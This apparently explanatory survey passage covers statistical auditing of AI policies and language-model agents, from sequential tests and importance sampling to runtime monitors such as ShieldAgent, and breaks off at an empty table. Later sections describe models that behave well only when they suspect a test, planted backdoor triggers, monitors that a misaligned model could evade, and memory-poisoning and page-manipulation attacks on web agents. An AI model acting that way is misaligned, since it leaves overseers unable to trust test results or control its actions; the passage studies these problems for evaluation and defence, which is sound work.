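Some policies are so clearly good or bad that testing a full batch is wasteful. A *sequential test* lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, the auditor sets a violation rate to accept and a higher rate to reject.

Suppose the auditor wants to accept a controller whose probability of violating the rule is at most 0.1 and reject one whose probability is at least 0.2. The program starts with a ratio of 1. Each violation multiplies the ratio by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each compliant decision multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. The auditor rejects the controller if the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/20. Five violations in a row are enough to reject it, and 26 compliant decisions in a row are enough to accept it. The auditor would reject the car controller, whose violation rate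 is 0.276, after about 30 decisions on average.

The chance of wrongly rejecting a controller with a rate of 0.1 is at most 1 in 20, because at that rate the ratio stays level on average and Ville's inequality, which also gave the bound for certificates, limits the probability that it ever reaches 20. The same argument applied to the inverse ratio bounds the chance of wrong acceptance. If the true rate lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the test may return either verdict. Early stopping can't shorten a clean audit for a very low rate, since ruling out one in a million at 95% confidence takes three million clean runs under any stopping rule.

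Snyder and colleagues built STEP, a sequential test that compares the success rates of two policies. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. If the evidence is still weak when the planned trials run out, the result is inconclusive. An auditor could use STEP to check whether a new version of a policy breaks a rule less often than the old one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to partial scores, and its tests stopped, on average, well before the 1,000 runs of a full batch.

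### The error from peeking

Stopping an audit early is unsafe with an ordinary confidence interval. Suppose an auditor computes a 95% interval after every hundred runs and stops as soon as its upper end is below the legal limit. Each check is another chance to pass a noncompliant policy by luck, so the total chance of a wrong pass can be well above 5%. Adding runs to a finished batch because the result was inconclusive has the same effect.

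Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if an auditor keeps recomputing a standard interval such as Hoeffding's or Clopper-Pearson's forever, at a small enough δ, there are true rates that the interval is certain to exclude at some point. They also found that six of seven earlier methods for estimating an MDP's unknown transition probabilities reused the full δ at every look, which invalidates the methods' correctness proofs.

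An auditor who plans the looks in advance can divide δ among them, for example by computing four intervals at 98.75% confidence each. A *confidence sequence* lets the auditor look after every run. For each candidate rate q, the program keeps a score that starts at 1. Before each run, it estimates the probability of a violation from the earlier runs. After the run, it multiplies the score by the probability this estimate gave to the observed outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q. If q is the true rate, the score's expected value stays at 1 and, by Ville's inequality, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The program discards every q whose score reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

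This freedom makes the interval wider. With a simple predictor that starts from one imaginary violation and one imaginary clean run, the upper end is about 1% after 1,000 real clean runs, compared with 0.37% for an exact two-sided interval planned for 1,000 runs. But confidence sequences use the data much more efficiently than crude ways of dividing δ. In the MDP problems that Kueffner and colleagues tested, their tool needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

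### Several prohibitions at once

If an auditor computes a separate 95% interval for each of ten prohibitions, using separate runs for each, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be as high as 40%. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes two corrections that keep this chance to at most δ across m intervals. If the intervals come from independent runs, the *Šidák correction* gives each one a confidence of (1 − δ)^(1/m). If they come from the same runs, their errors may occur together, and the *Bonferroni correction* gives each one an error probability of δ/m.

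With ten prohibitions and an overall δ of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction sets δ to 0.005 for each. By Hoeffding's bound, a margin of 0.01 then requires 29,958 runs instead of 18,445, and the same runs can be used for all ten prohibitions. If none of n runs breaks a prohibition, the upper bound on each violation probability is about 5.3/n instead of 3/n. An auditor who only needs the probability of breaking *any* of the ten can use one violation test for all ten, without the correction.

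The same problem arises when a company audits twenty versions of a policy and releases the one with the lowest measured rate, because that low rate may be due to chance. The company needs to either correct for computing twenty intervals or audit the chosen version again with fresh samples.

### A car on a racetrack

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to neural policies for Racetrack, a simple driving game. A car on a grid can change its speed by at most one unit along each axis per step and must reach the goal line without hitting a wall. The road is slippery, so each change fails with probability 0.2. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The simulator sends it the current state, receives an action and draws the outcome at random.

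For each cell of the map, the audit estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, using runs of at most 10,000 steps. On the smallest map, this probability was mostly below 0.1. On the two larger maps, it was above 0.5 in substantial areas, even though the policies tested there had the highest returns in training.

The maps also revealed faults that the training curve did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, one policy's average return rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. Another policy, trained only from the starting line of a ring-shaped track, learned to drive along the bottom but never along the top. *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, the project's website, describes a training method that uses such estimates to concentrate on the weak regions. This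 extra training produces a new policy, which needs its own audit.

Gros and colleagues then enlarged one map until its model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly increased, but the computing time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, mainly because each run became longer. Policy quality had a larger effect. Very bad and very good policies were quick to assess because nearly all their runs ended the same way, whereas mediocre ones needed many more runs. The whole scaling study, which covered every cell of every map, took 158,377 hours of processing.

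The 95% guarantee applies to each cell separately. One of the original maps has 30 by 33 cells, so up to about 50 of its 990 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. This hardly matters to an engineer looking for weak regions, but a certifier who wanted every cell to be correct would need the correction for multiple intervals.

### PyDSMC

The Racetrack study needed a formal model of the game. PyDSMC, a Python toolbox released in 2025, removes this requirement. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues designed it for any environment with the Gymnasium interface, the usual standard in reinforcement learning. This interface requires only two commands, one to reset the environment and one to take a step. The user supplies the violation test as a short function that reads the record of a run.

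For a yes/no property such as a collision, PyDSMC uses the normal confidence interval by default. If the user asks for a sound method, it uses Clopper-Pearson for a fixed number of runs or an absolute margin. For a margin relative to the estimated value, it uses EBStop, which checks after each run whether it can stop. In Gros and colleagues' experiments, the Clopper-Pearson interval took about twice as many runs as the normal one.

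Researchers tested trained agents on eight benchmarks. In a driving task, the agent crashed in 8% of runs. In a grid world with moving obstacles, the agent reached the goal in only 49% of runs, yet its collision rate was 0.0. Because the average run was long, the researchers concluded that the agent often stood still until time ran out.

PyDSMC reported the collision rate with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0 and treated 1,000 runs as enough to reach the requested precision. An exact interval for 1,000 runs without a collision would extend to 0.37%. Using the default normal interval matters less when some runs contain violations. For a simulated running robot, 0.9% of 2,000 runs ended with a negative score, and the normal interval was 0.49% to 1.31%, while an exact one would be about 0.53% to 1.42%. PyDSMC's sound option is therefore the better choice for checking a prohibition.

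### Policies with memory

An ordinary audit works unchanged for a recurrent network, as long as the auditor resets the network's memory, or *hidden state*, before every run. An auditor may also want to know whether the policy would act safely in a particular situation, regardless of how it got there. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this with a tool called RNN-ProVe.

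The difficulty is that most lists of numbers that could serve as a hidden state would never occur in a real run. RNN-ProVe handles this in three steps:

1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. Train a classifier on these records to recognise hidden states that the policy can really have in a given situation.
3. For the situation of interest, draw random hidden states, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how many make the policy choose a forbidden action.

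The result is the share of accepted hidden states that lead to a violation. Its margin of error is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, a margin for that measurement, and a margin for the sampling. Hoeffding's bound gives the last two. If the measured error rate is 1% and the two margins are 2% each, the total is 5%. At 99.9% confidence, this requires about 10,400 validation examples and the same number of accepted hidden states.

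Marzari and Marchesini tested collision avoidance on grids of three sizes. They also tested a task in which two agents have to push a box together, where failing to push counts as the violation. These are averages over ten policies per task, with 99% confidence:

| Task | Slower baseline | Sampling without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 |
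| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | no answer in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | – | – | 1.18% | 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | – | – | 1.73% | 2.12 |

The baseline calculates the share without sampling and took about 18 minutes on the 8 × 8 grid. RNN-ProVe took a few hundredths of a second, probably not counting the training of the classifier. Without the classifier, sampling on the smallest grid overstated the share by a factor of about 17, because most of the violations came from memory states that the policy could never reach.

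The result therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy. On the 4 × 4 grid, Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which hidden states are possible, and using that knowledge in the baseline changed its result only from 1.43% to 1.44%. They didn't make this check on the larger grids. The 8 × 8 baseline used the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement between the two methods doesn't test the classifier.

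The stated margin may also be too small, because the classifier's error rate is measured over all the examples it judges, but the violation share only over those it accepts. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted about 127,000 of a million random hidden states and had an error rate of 1.64%. If that rate held for the random states, it misjudged about 16,400 of them. In the worst case, these would all be possible memories that it rejected and that lead to a violation, and the true violation share would be about 12% instead of 0.79%.

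RNN-ProVe counts every possible hidden state equally, so the share of violations it reports, even if correct, is not the probability of a violation per run. The violation rate over inputs is not that probability either. RNN-ProVe's maps of violations by grid cell are more useful for finding situations in which the policy depends too heavily on its history.

### What the guarantee assumes

These statistics account only for sampling error, and they assume that the runs are independent. If a simulator accidentally reuses 100 random seeds ten times each, a deterministic policy produces 1,000 records but only 100 different runs, so the bound after an audit that finds no violations is 3%, not 0.3%. Independence also fails if an agent keeps notes from one run to the next, or if a robot's gripper wears out during the tests.

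The policy must stay fixed during sampling. Training curves don't meet this condition, because the policy changes while researchers collect the scores and often takes random exploratory actions as well. When Gros and colleagues evaluated agents separately, the training curve usually fell outside the interval for the agent's true performance. The version that looked best in training was also substantially worse than the best available version.

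The *violation test* has to be reliable. If it detects only 80% of violating runs, the true rate is 1.25 times the measured rate, even with no sampling error. Some faulty tests never detect anything. The usage example for PyDSMC defines a crash as a final reward of exactly −100, but applies this test to a running robot whose reward depends on its speed and effort, so the measured crash rate would almost certainly be zero for any policy. An auditor can catch this kind of fault by first testing a policy that is known to break the rule. The simulator can also produce false violations. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a few simulated crashes disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps, though almost all remained.

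Runs must have a *finite length*, and the result applies only to that length. The delivery robot from the previous section falls off the ramp within five steps with probability 0.041, but its probability of ever falling is 0.1. Longer runs bring the two probabilities closer but don't, in general, make them equal. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has landed on tails every time so far. Heads is certain to come up eventually unless its probability is zero. No finite number of tails is enough to tell whether it is zero without further information, such as a minimum probability for every possible event.

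Finally, the test situations must have the *same distribution* as those the policy will meet in use. With the mixture of roads described earlier, auditing only busy roads would give a violation probability of 0.1, although the average over all roads is 0.23. Gros and colleagues tested a Racetrack policy on a road where speed changes failed half the time instead of a fifth. Its chance of reaching the goal matched the best possible value only near the goal line. A policy that can recognise a test and behave differently during it also breaks this assumption, even if the auditor copies the real situations closely.

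## Rare violations and the limits of testing

Plain sampling requires three million runs without a violation to rule out a violation rate of one in a million. Auditors can often use far fewer runs by making dangerous situations more common in the test than in use and then correcting for the difference.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use, and q(x) its probability in the auditor's own distribution, called the *proposal*. The auditor draws n situations from the proposal and records v(x) = 1 if the policy breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated violation probability is

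μ̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · v(xᵢ)

Each violation counts less if the proposal distribution q made it more common. The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every situation x that can occur in use and lead to a violation.

Suppose 0.1% of a car's trips are in fog and another 0.1% are on ice. The controller breaks a rule on 10% of foggy trips, on half of icy ones and never otherwise, so the violation probability is 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006. A batch of 1,000 ordinary trips has a 55% chance of containing no violations. If we instead sample 40% foggy, 40% icy and 20% other trips, 1,000 trips produce about 240 violations. Each has weight 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025, the condition's real frequency divided by its sampled frequency. The estimate is then 240 × 0.0025 / 1,000 = 0.0006. Plain sampling would need more than 500,000 trips to be as precise.

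An auditor who suspects only fog might instead choose 90% fog and 0.01% ice. A batch of 1,000 trips then contains about 90 violations in fog and, 95% of the time, none on ice. Such a batch gives an estimate of about 0.0001, with a normal 95% interval from 0.00008 to 0.00012, although the true value is six times the estimate. In most of the remaining batches, a single violation on ice has weight 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, which is 17 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but about 95% of audits produce an underestimate with a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

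Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here μ is the true violation probability, r is how often the proposal produces a violation, and χ² measures how much the mix of violations under the proposal differs from the mix in use. The good proposal has r = 0.24, and its χ² is 0 because a sixth of its violations occur in fog, as in use. The bad one has r = 0.09 but a χ² of about 1,250, which makes its variance eight times that of plain sampling. The auditor can't see this in a typical batch, because it contains none of the violations that would reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that such diagnostics are least reliable when the proposal is worst.

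Good proposals are harder to build for long runs. If the proposal changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000.

### Learning where a controller fails

Testers may not know before an audit which conditions matter, such as ice. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict failures from the starting situation. The final controller failed too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they used records of earlier, weaker versions from the same training run.

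If f(x) is the probability of failure from situation x, the best proposal is proportional to p(x)·√f(x). In the example above, it would put 31% of trips in fog and 69% on ice. To sample from this proposal, the program draws an ordinary starting situation, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the controller only on the situations it keeps.

Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find one failure (the median of five controllers) and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence:

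| Task | Goal | Random testing | With predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Driving | Estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | Find a failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Humanoid | Estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The humanoid controller had trained for 300,000 episodes, and estimating its failure rate by random testing would have taken longer than training it. In another experiment, random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the controller, so it couldn't rank those 36. The guided method selected a version more than three times as reliable.

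The reduction in testing is much smaller for estimation than for search, because a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind. Uesato and colleagues checked the accuracy of their estimates by also running 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. An auditor who needs importance sampling usually can't run that many. The method also assumes that the final controller fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

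### Splitting

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. For a car that might hit a wall, the stages can be shrinking distances L₁ > L₂ > … > 0:

P(hit) = P(closer than L₁) × P(closer than L₂ | closer than L₁) × …

The adaptive version chooses the distances as it goes:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and record how close each one gets to the wall.
2. Set the next distance so that 10% of the runs reach it, and discard the others.
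3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and give each copy new random events from that point on.
4. Repeat until the distance is zero, then multiply the shares of survivors.

Six stages with a probability of 10% each multiply to one in a million, which can be estimated from about 6,000 runs, many of them partial. In the ideal case, the standard error of this estimate is about 23% of the true value. With plain sampling, 6,000 runs would almost certainly produce no collisions.

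Splitting needs a score that measures how close a run is to a violation. Distance works for collisions, but an agent that releases a payment without a second signature may show no sign of the violation one step earlier.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to text. The program pauses the language model at intervals, sorts the unfinished texts into groups and gives every group about the same number of copies. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished stories look harmless and two look ominous. The program continues with 50 of each, giving the harmless ones a total weight of 0.98 and the ominous ones 0.02. At the end, it adds up the weights of the stories that turned out toxic to estimate the probability of a toxic story. This estimate is correct on average however the program sorts the texts, but good sorting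 reduces its variance.

For one story opening, the true probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Sorting by the toxicity of the text so far was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because the early part of a story gives little indication of how it will end. Sorting the early text by the model's internal activations instead was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Even then, with 14,336 samples per estimate, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the true probability.

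Liu and colleagues also changed the definition of "toxic" after sampling. Two importance-sampling methods used proposals built for extremely toxic stories. When the researchers reused the samples to estimate the probability of a broader category, both methods underestimated it by about 60%. The versions of splitting that used activations were off by about 1% to 2%. A company that extends a prohibition after an audit may therefore need to build new proposals, not just recalculate from its old samples.

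### Finding a violation and estimating its rate

*Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, trains a search to find likely failures. The policy stays fixed while the search controls its surroundings, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and other drivers' moves. Reinforcement learning or a tree search chooses these disturbances to maximise a reward with two parts:

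Σₜ log p(disturbance at step t) − (penalty if the run does not fail)

The penalty grows with the run's distance from failure, which guides the search toward failures even before it has found one. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so more likely failures score higher. If the car crashes after either one violent gust with probability 0.0001 or three moderate gusts with probability 0.1 each, the moderate gusts score higher because their joint probability is 0.001. Mazouni and colleagues review related searches that use either genetic algorithms or a statistical model that predicts which untried environment will bring the policy closest to a violation.

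If a deterministic policy fails on a sequence that has probability 0.001, the violation probability in the simulator is at least 0.001. This gives no upper limit, because many other sequences may also lead to failure.

A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure rate either, unless the auditor knows what the search covered. A random sample with no failures supports a bound because every situation had a known chance of selection, and a complete solver supports a proof because it covers every input. Uesato and colleagues also tried a search that reran a controller from every starting position where it had failed in training. The search found no failures for one humanoid controller, which had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others.

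Conversely, it is sometimes possible to estimate a rate without finding an example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but the outputs behave like random numbers, so each has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

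### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton tested such estimates on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal digits. The task was to estimate how often the model ranks a particular token (a word or part of one) as the most likely to come next. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

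Two of the methods use importance sampling, with proposals that favour inputs likely to produce the token. A third, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, instead records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts in every possible way. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the method is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

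Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the decomposition, and both beat plain sampling. However, the scoring was generous because Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's results, many of which were zero, with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A real auditor wouldn't have those probabilities.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned zero and the decomposition overestimated the probabilities. The paper's own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, while the decomposition scored better when underestimates were penalized much more. The decomposition is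 therefore the safer choice for an auditor worried about missing a catastrophe. The rarest reference values are uncertain, because 4.3 billion runs contain only about four occurrences of an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often five open chat models give a harmful answer to a fixed request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

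The proposal distribution comes from the same model with a vector added to its activations that makes it less likely to refuse. Reweighting its answers gave estimates that matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates changed greatly with the wording of the request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, but one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised it to 0.28. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to confirm the lower estimate, which would be too low if the proposal missed some kinds of harmful answer.

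Yang and colleagues checked much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as a particular token appearing. They built the proposal by fine-tuning the model's weights towards the event while limiting how far it departed from the original. For token events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even including the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. In their comparison, the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores texts by making successive local changes, never found events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

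### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may have to decide whether to release a model that will receive a thousand times as many requests as it did in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst test requests to forecast how likely the worst requests after release are to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for each test request, then fit a line to the ten highest values. The line is fitted on a scale chosen because −log of the highest probability is expected to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

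Suppose the worst request in a hundred has probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst in ten thousand, and applying it once more gives about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400, for the worst in a hundred thousand.

The main test used Claude models and requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the value for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The 28% of forecasts outside that range must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those of a simpler method, which fits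 a bell curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A smaller experiment used sampled answers, and the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates and accurately predicted the worst request in unseen data. But they randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test and the "deployment", so the two sets were very similar. Neither team studied what happens when users or attackers change what they ask, and that change could matter more than the number of requests.

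### Violations that no feasible sample contains

Suppose a policy misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 64-bit code. A tester who tried a million random codes per second for a century would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of finding it. Splitting wouldn't help, because a code with 63 correct bits has no more effect than any other wrong code. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test of its outputs will detect.

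In this case, the probability of a violation on random inputs is negligible, and a perfect estimate would confirm it. But anyone who knows the code can cause a violation at will, so a low violation rate on random inputs offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

### When the policy suspects a test

During tests, recent language models often say they suspect they are being tested. If this suspicion changes their behaviour, the violation rate in testing can differ from the rate in use. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it suspects a test and breaks it in 1% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, its violation rate is 0.1% in testing and 0.9% in use. More test runs would narrow the confidence interval around 0.1% without bringing the estimate closer to 0.9%.

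Clean results also become weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. If it was suspicious in 2,700 of 3,000 clean runs, only 300 runs show how it behaves when it believes the task is real, and the 95% upper bound on its violation rate in that case is about 1% instead of 0.1%. If it was suspicious in every run, the test gives no bound on that rate. Reweighting can't fix this, because importance sampling requires the proposal distribution to include every kind of situation that can lead to a violation, and in this case it includes no situations that the model believes are real.

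A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always change its behaviour. An auditor can look for a change by comparing the runs in which the model's output mentions a test with the runs in which it doesn't. The comparison isn't conclusive, because suspicion may not show in the output, and the tasks that arouse it may be unusual in other ways.

Wu and Hilton discuss a model that checks for signs of real use and behaves well only when it finds none. They propose estimating how often such a model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be so strict that the model could never meet it by accident. They did not test this idea, and their experiments used far simpler inputs.

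### Looking inside the policy and monitoring its use

Access to a policy's internals can partly compensate for the limits of testing, because some estimates then don't require finding an input that triggers the violation. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the methods based on activations avoided many of the zero estimates that importance sampling produced. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses no samples and calculates how a distribution of inputs passes through each layer. This method can also beat sampling on rare events, but the networks have random weights, so the result doesn't yet extend to trained policies.

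This evidence is still far from a safety guarantee. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic, partly because the sampler may reach activations that no real text produces. Their largest model had four layers, and nobody has shown that these methods can expose deliberately hidden behaviour in a large model.

Monitoring a policy in use avoids the mismatch between test and real situations and can cover far more runs than any test. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of unwanted behaviour among real requests. If it rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the developer could act before any violation occurred. They did not try this in a live system. The method also depends on recognising the behaviour, and Angell and colleagues warn that automated judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could evade them. With a planted code, monitoring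 might give no warning before the first violation.

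## Checking language-model agents against written rules

Most of the policies described so far receive numbers and choose from a short list of actions. A language-model agent reads text, such as an email or a web page, and responds with text. A program interprets part of the agent's response as a call to a software tool, such as one that sends a file to an address.

Solver-based proofs can't yet cover language-model agents. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had about 70,000 parameters and were among the hardest networks to verify, whereas even small language models now have billions. Deciding which inputs a proof should cover is also hard, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of an email. The rules are also usually sentences in a handbook, which a program can't evaluate as written.

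Most checks examine the agent's proposed actions rather than the model's weights. A *reference monitor* is a program that intercepts every tool call before it runs and blocks any that break a rule.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Take the rule "do not send personal data outside the organisation". With f for a file and r for a recipient, it becomes

(personal(f) ∧ external(r)) → ¬send(f, r)

Suppose an agent is about to send the file res.txt to alex@external.com. The monitor's verdict depends on six steps:

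| Step | Example | Exact or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the sentence into a formula | Does a contractor count as "outside"? | Judged, by a person or a language model |
| Recognise the action | The tool call names a file and an address | Exact |
| Classify the recipient | Look up external.com in a list of company domains | Exact, if the list is complete |
| Follow the data between files | res.txt is a copy of a file that includes b.txt | Exact, if the effect of every tool is known |
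| Find personal data | Run a detector on b.txt | Judged, by a learned classifier |
| Evaluate the formula | All three predicates are true, so block | Exact |

If the detector overlooks a phone number, the monitor evaluates the formula correctly and still lets the file out.

Errors in the translation are harder to notice because they affect every later verdict. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, give an example from the handbook of the software company GitLab. The policy forbids users to access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorisation. The rule that a language model extracted from it is

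(is_confidential_data ∧ ¬is_authorized_user) → ¬delete_data

This rule covers only deletion, so a monitor with no other rule would let an agent email the data to anyone. The formula also uses "is_authorized_user", while the accompanying list of predicates defines "user_authorized", so a program that matched names exactly couldn't evaluate the formula.

Proofs can cover parts of the translation from a written policy to a checking program. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns the policy into a formal specification, then writes a checking program with a proof that the program matches the specification. If the model misread the policy when it wrote the specification, the proof would still succeed. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to look for sequences of tool calls on which the generated compliance checks conflict with a separate model of the tools. A conflict exposes a mistake in the checks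 or the tool model, but this method doesn't detect a misreading that both share. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists translation from prose among the field's open problems.

Once the rules are formal, much stronger results are possible. *Tether* (2026) describes proofs that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to a forbidden state, such as secret data reaching the agent's context. These proofs cover everything the rules permit, so they hold however the language model behaves. *Soteria* (2026) applies a program verifier to the agent's whole plan before the first step runs. The verifier has to prove that every tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible execution obeys the rules. Checking the plan first can keep an agent from being stopped by a monitor halfway through a task, for example when it has already deleted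 the original of a file and then isn't allowed to send the file.

### ShieldAgent

Chen and colleagues built ShieldAgent, a language-model agent that monitors other agents. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the policy documents into separate policies and translates each one into predicates and temporal-logic rules.
2. It rewrites vague rules and merges duplicates until nothing changes or a budget runs out. Human experts may correct the result.
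3. A program groups the rules by action. All the rules that bear on sending a file, for example, form one *probabilistic rule circuit*.
4. When the monitored agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the circuit for that action. It then makes each predicate true or false by searching the agent's history, putting a yes/no question to a model, or calling a content-moderation service.
5. Generated code checks each rule, and the circuit combines the rules into a verdict.

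Each rule r has a learned weight θᵣ. For a combination ω of truth values, the circuit computes

P(ω) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵣ θᵣ · [ω satisfies r] )

where the bracket is 1 if ω satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent compares taking the action with not taking it, while every other predicate keeps its value. It allows the action if P(taken) − P(not taken) is at least a threshold ε.

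Suppose ε is 0, the file contains personal data, the recipient is external, and the privacy rule has weight 2. Only refusing satisfies the rule, so refusing gets e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and sending gets 0.12. Sending scores 0.76 less than refusing, so ShieldAgent blocks the file. Suppose there is also a second rule, "if the user asks for a file to be sent, send it", with weight 3. Sending satisfies only the second rule, and refusing satisfies only the first. Sending now gets e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73, so ShieldAgent allows it, even though it certainly breaks the privacy rule. The 0.73 reflects the relative weights of the rules, not the probability that sending complies with them.

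The rules are therefore *soft*, since a hard rule would have infinite weight. Chen and colleagues chose finite weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate or matter less than others, and enforcing all of them strictly would block many harmless actions. ShieldAgent learns the weights from actions labelled safe or unsafe. A rule's weight cancels out of the comparison whenever the rule holds both with and without the action, as it does when its condition isn't met. If no training example meets the condition, the rule keeps its random starting weight. Serious prohibitions that rarely apply are the most likely to have this problem. ShieldAgent also reports which rules an action violates, so a company could block every violation of its most important rules, whatever their weights.

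### ShieldAgent's accuracy and cost

The benchmark has 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent in six environments, including an online shop, GitLab and a customer database. Half the runs obey every policy. In the other half, the researchers made the agent break at least one by planting misleading examples in its memory or by manipulating the web page. These are averages over the two kinds of attack:

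| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | Violated rules identified | GPT-4o queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
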